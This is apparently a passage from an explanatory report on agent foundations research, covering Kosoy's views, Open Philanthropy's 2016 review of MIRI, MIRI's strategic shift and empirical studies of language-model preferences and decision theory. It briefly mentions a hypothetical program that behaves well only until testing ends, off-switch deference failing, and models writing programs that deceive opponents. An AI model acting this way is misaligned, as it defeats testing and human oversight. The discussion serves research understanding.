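In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy argues that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without an underlying theory. A trend found across several generations of systems may fail if behaviour changes abruptly beyond the measured range or developers switch to a different algorithm. The program that serves hospital patients only until its tests end is an extreme case, because each successful day of testing makes observers more confident in it.

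A proof changes what researchers have to check. The off-switch theorem, for example, replaces the question of whether a robot will let a person stop it with questions about the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgement. Carey, Neth, and Garber and colleagues each dropped an assumption of the original game and found ways for deference to fail. Kosoy doesn't expect a complete proof of safety for every system. She compares her aim to cryptography, where people rely on unproven conjectures with strong evidence behind them.

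Kosoy also thinks theorists can get further without experiments than physicists could, because algorithms are mathematical objects. They still need to know which features of the real world to assume, and she considers it plausible that physics and other sciences already tell us enough. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, gives some reason to doubt this. Theorists have proved that training a neural network can be infeasible on arbitrary data, even when the network could represent the right answer. Yet training works on text, images and sound, so the world must have some property that makes it learnable. As Kosoy says, nobody has a mathematical description of that property.

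She describes three ways her theory could affect real systems. Researchers could combine it with a future theory of deep learning, or use it to design new algorithms that they understand from the start. They could also prove results about a simple algorithm and build a practical one that resembles it. Deep Q-learning, a method for training neural networks by reward, has this relationship to an older method with a mathematical theory. This last route needs the fewest breakthroughs, but the proofs cover only the simple algorithm. AssistanceZero, which turned the assistance game into a working program, shows that a formal model can at least guide engineering.

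### The case against

The agents in the theorems are very unlike trained networks. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, and the agent in the tiling theorem is more certain of its own future choices than any real agent could be. A trained network has limited computation, and it may rely on many learned shortcuts and have no part that anyone could identify as a utility function. A theorem about an ideal agent applies to the network only if the network resembles that agent in the ways the proof requires, and for most of these theorems nobody knows how to check that.

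Few engineers have used the results either. Kosoy told Petillo that her work and MIRI's had very little contact with experiments, though she hoped to set up an experimental group. The programme's concepts have spread further than its theorems. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said, speaking for themselves, that many of the agent foundations team's ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Ideas such as corrigibility can help engineers notice a problem, but they don't give them a way to solve it.

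### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to assess the programme by its output. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work from the previous 18 months and received five papers and results. Four were about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The other was about a system that can reason reliably about computations like its own.

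Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, split up the written work so that two of them reviewed each piece. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda.

Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its outside reviewer, and a draft by Kosoy divided opinion. Open Philanthropy summarised the advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risks. They agreed strongly that the work was especially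 unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It was uncertain of its verdict because few people were qualified to judge the work, and it wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem. In 2017 it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*).

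The review is limited evidence about how much progress MIRI had made. At Open Philanthropy's request, the sample favoured work by newer staff. It included logical induction, which Demski and colleagues now want to use in their theory of trust, but no outside reviewer assessed that result because MIRI hadn't yet written it up. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence either way. The advisers' doubts about relevance are harder to dismiss, because the leading AI systems are now built with deep learning, where the advisers expected MIRI's agenda to help least.

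### Why MIRI turned away

MIRI had moved its main effort elsewhere long before it closed the programme. According to its mission and strategy update (MIRI, 2024), it focused on agent foundations from 2013 and turned in 2017 to alignment research with more engineering. In 2020 Soares wrote that this second effort had "largely failed" too. MIRI neither shrank nor tried to expand its agent foundations team. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people.

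MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might slow AI development. A later MIRI newsletter announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways with it. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) held that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

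MIRI's decision was mostly a judgement about time. It praised the team's research, and was pessimistic about the whole field of alignment, which it thought mostly avoided the central difficulties. Soares and Yudkowsky believe that people should find ways to enhance their intelligence before they attempt technical alignment. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a note to the MIRI update. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help it produce theoretical frameworks to support regulation.

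Kosoy draws a different conclusion from the shortage of time. She argues that a delay in AI development is useful only if people use it well, and that the most important use is working on theory. But when she spoke to Petillo, she expected several decades to pass before AI posed an existential risk. Someone who expects only a few years, and no pause, has much less reason to rely on a theory that is still at an early stage. A reader of MIRI's update replied that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, so we can't conclude from slow progress so far that the problem will stay unsolved. That is a good argument for more researchers, but we can't tell from it how long they would need.

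### Between mathematics and science

Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. A mathematician can study any consistent set of axioms, but Altair wants to understand agents in the real world. He works almost entirely by reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. He writes that he has never felt he needed an experiment next.

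He gives several reasons. Agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so he thinks people can study it without examining a particular agent. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one as an experiment would be too dangerous. Existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, whereas people already know the laws that govern AI systems, such as the mathematics of computation. They still need to work out how systems that follow those laws will behave.

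Altair's favourite comparison is with the theory of computation. Alan Turing wanted to understand real computation, but Altair doubts that Turing needed experiments for his 1936 paper. Computer scientists likewise developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone could build quantum computers.

A commenter objected that computation may be an unusually lucky case. Many ideas seem clear but have no neat formal definition, and people remember the abstract mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. The commenter added that Altair could test his theories on people and on current AI models, which are easy to experiment with. If a theory of agents makes no predictions about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first very powerful AI. Another reader cited Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines as successes of abstract reasoning. The critic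 replied that such theories succeeded only after scientists had checked them against observations and corrected their mistakes.

Altair's argument works best for definitions and theorems, which no experiment can refute. But experiments can show whether a system comes close enough to a theorem's assumptions for the theorem to be useful. Experiments can also test his claim that current models don't display the phenomenon.

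### Whether language models have utility functions

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have preferences that fit a utility function. They gave a model descriptions of two outcomes and made it choose one. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first. They then fitted a utility to each outcome $x$, with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

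$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

The models they tested included GPT-4o and members of the Llama and Qwen families. This formula fitted the choices of more capable models better. Those models were also less likely to prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, and in the largest models such cycles occurred less than 1 per cent of the time. The more capable models' utilities for lotteries also came closer to the average utility of the prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires.

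These results suggest that the model of decision-making used throughout agent foundations may describe language models better as those models improve. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in how researchers present survey questions can greatly change the preferences that leading language models express. A utility function that fits a model's answers to one set of questions may therefore not fit its answers to the same questions in another format.

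Forced choices also make preferences look more complete than they may be. The woman who can't decide between law and music would pick one if she had to, and if her answers varied, the formula would rate the jobs about equally. An experimenter could tell indifference from incomplete preferences by slightly improving one option, as the extra 100 dollars did for her. Even if the formula fit a model's choices perfectly, that wouldn't show that the model acts to bring about the outcomes it picks.

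### Whether language models pursue goals

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) examines how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal someone gives it. In a simulated world of blocks, for example, a model might have to build a tall tower after measuring the blocks with an unreliable instrument. The researchers first tested the model on parts of the task, such as measuring and stacking. From these results they estimated how well it could do the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared that estimate with its actual performance.

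They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent from task to task, and prompts that urged it to try harder made only a moderate difference. The measure is how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue its goal, so a weak model can be fully goal-directed if it does everything it can. MEG instead scored the mouse by how well the goal of getting cheese predicted its movements. The result gives some support to Altair's view that current models are poor examples of ideal agents, but it also shows that researchers can measure how far the models fall short.

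### Newcomb's problem and games between programs

Other researchers have tested how language models reason about agents that can predict them. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Kosoy describes to Petillo. One box contains $1,000, and another contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take both boxes or only the second. A predictor has put the million in the second box only if it expected the agent to leave the first.

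If the predictor is right with probability $p$, an agent that treats its choice as evidence expects $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ dollars from taking one box and $1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000(1-p)$ from taking both. It therefore takes one box whenever $p$ is above 0.5005. A causal decision theorist takes both, because her choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) includes some questions with answers that every decision theorist accepts, such as what a particular theory recommends, and others about what an agent should do when the theories disagree. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and other developers. The models differed considerably in their attitudes, but each was fairly consistent across kinds of question. Models that answered more of the uncontroversial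 questions correctly tended to favour evidential decision theory.

Two copies of a model that reasons evidentially would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, while two causal reasoners would defect. But a model may give one answer when discussing decision theory and act differently when completing a task. The correlation between ability and evidential reasoning also doesn't show that greater ability causes it, since developers may have trained the more capable models on different texts.

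In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs to play for them in games where players can read one another's code. The models played repeatedly, so they could revise their programs in response to their opponents'. Some wrote cooperative programs, while others tried to maximise their own payoff or deceive their opponents. Language models can therefore play the kind of game that Tennenholtz described without anyone writing a FairBot for them. But the experiment doesn't show that they will cooperate reliably. There is a proof that no program can exploit FairBot, but there is usually no such proof for a program that a language model writes.

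All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so it's an open question whether their results hold for more capable models. Kosoy thinks experiments alone can't answer this kind of question.

### Size and funding

The field remains very small. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the learning-theoretic agenda has the equivalent of three full-time researchers. It gives figures for several neighbouring lines of research, but not for agent foundations as a whole.

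| Line of research | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions, including natural latents | 1–10 |
| Formal theory of corrigibility and related behaviour | 1–10 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 |
| Adjusting the outputs of existing models | More than 500 |

These are rough estimates. The reviewers used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry, and say they aren't specialists in most of the subjects. But even if the estimates are very wrong, theory would still be far behind the work on existing models, which AI companies mostly pay for themselves.

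Arb Research lists four funders of the learning-theoretic agenda: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two British government bodies (the research agency ARIA and the AI Security Institute), and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy in 2016, when its advisers doubted MIRI's related agenda.

Funding for individual researchers has been less secure. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, had not yet secured a grant, and had set up a page where readers could pay for his research. He has since joined Gillen, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Hänni in a five-person team at an organisation called Resolution. Their announcement, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, says that they want to continue the tradition that produced logical induction, functional decision theory and reflective oracles, and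 that joining Resolution doesn't mean they endorse all its other work. The team plans to hire more people.
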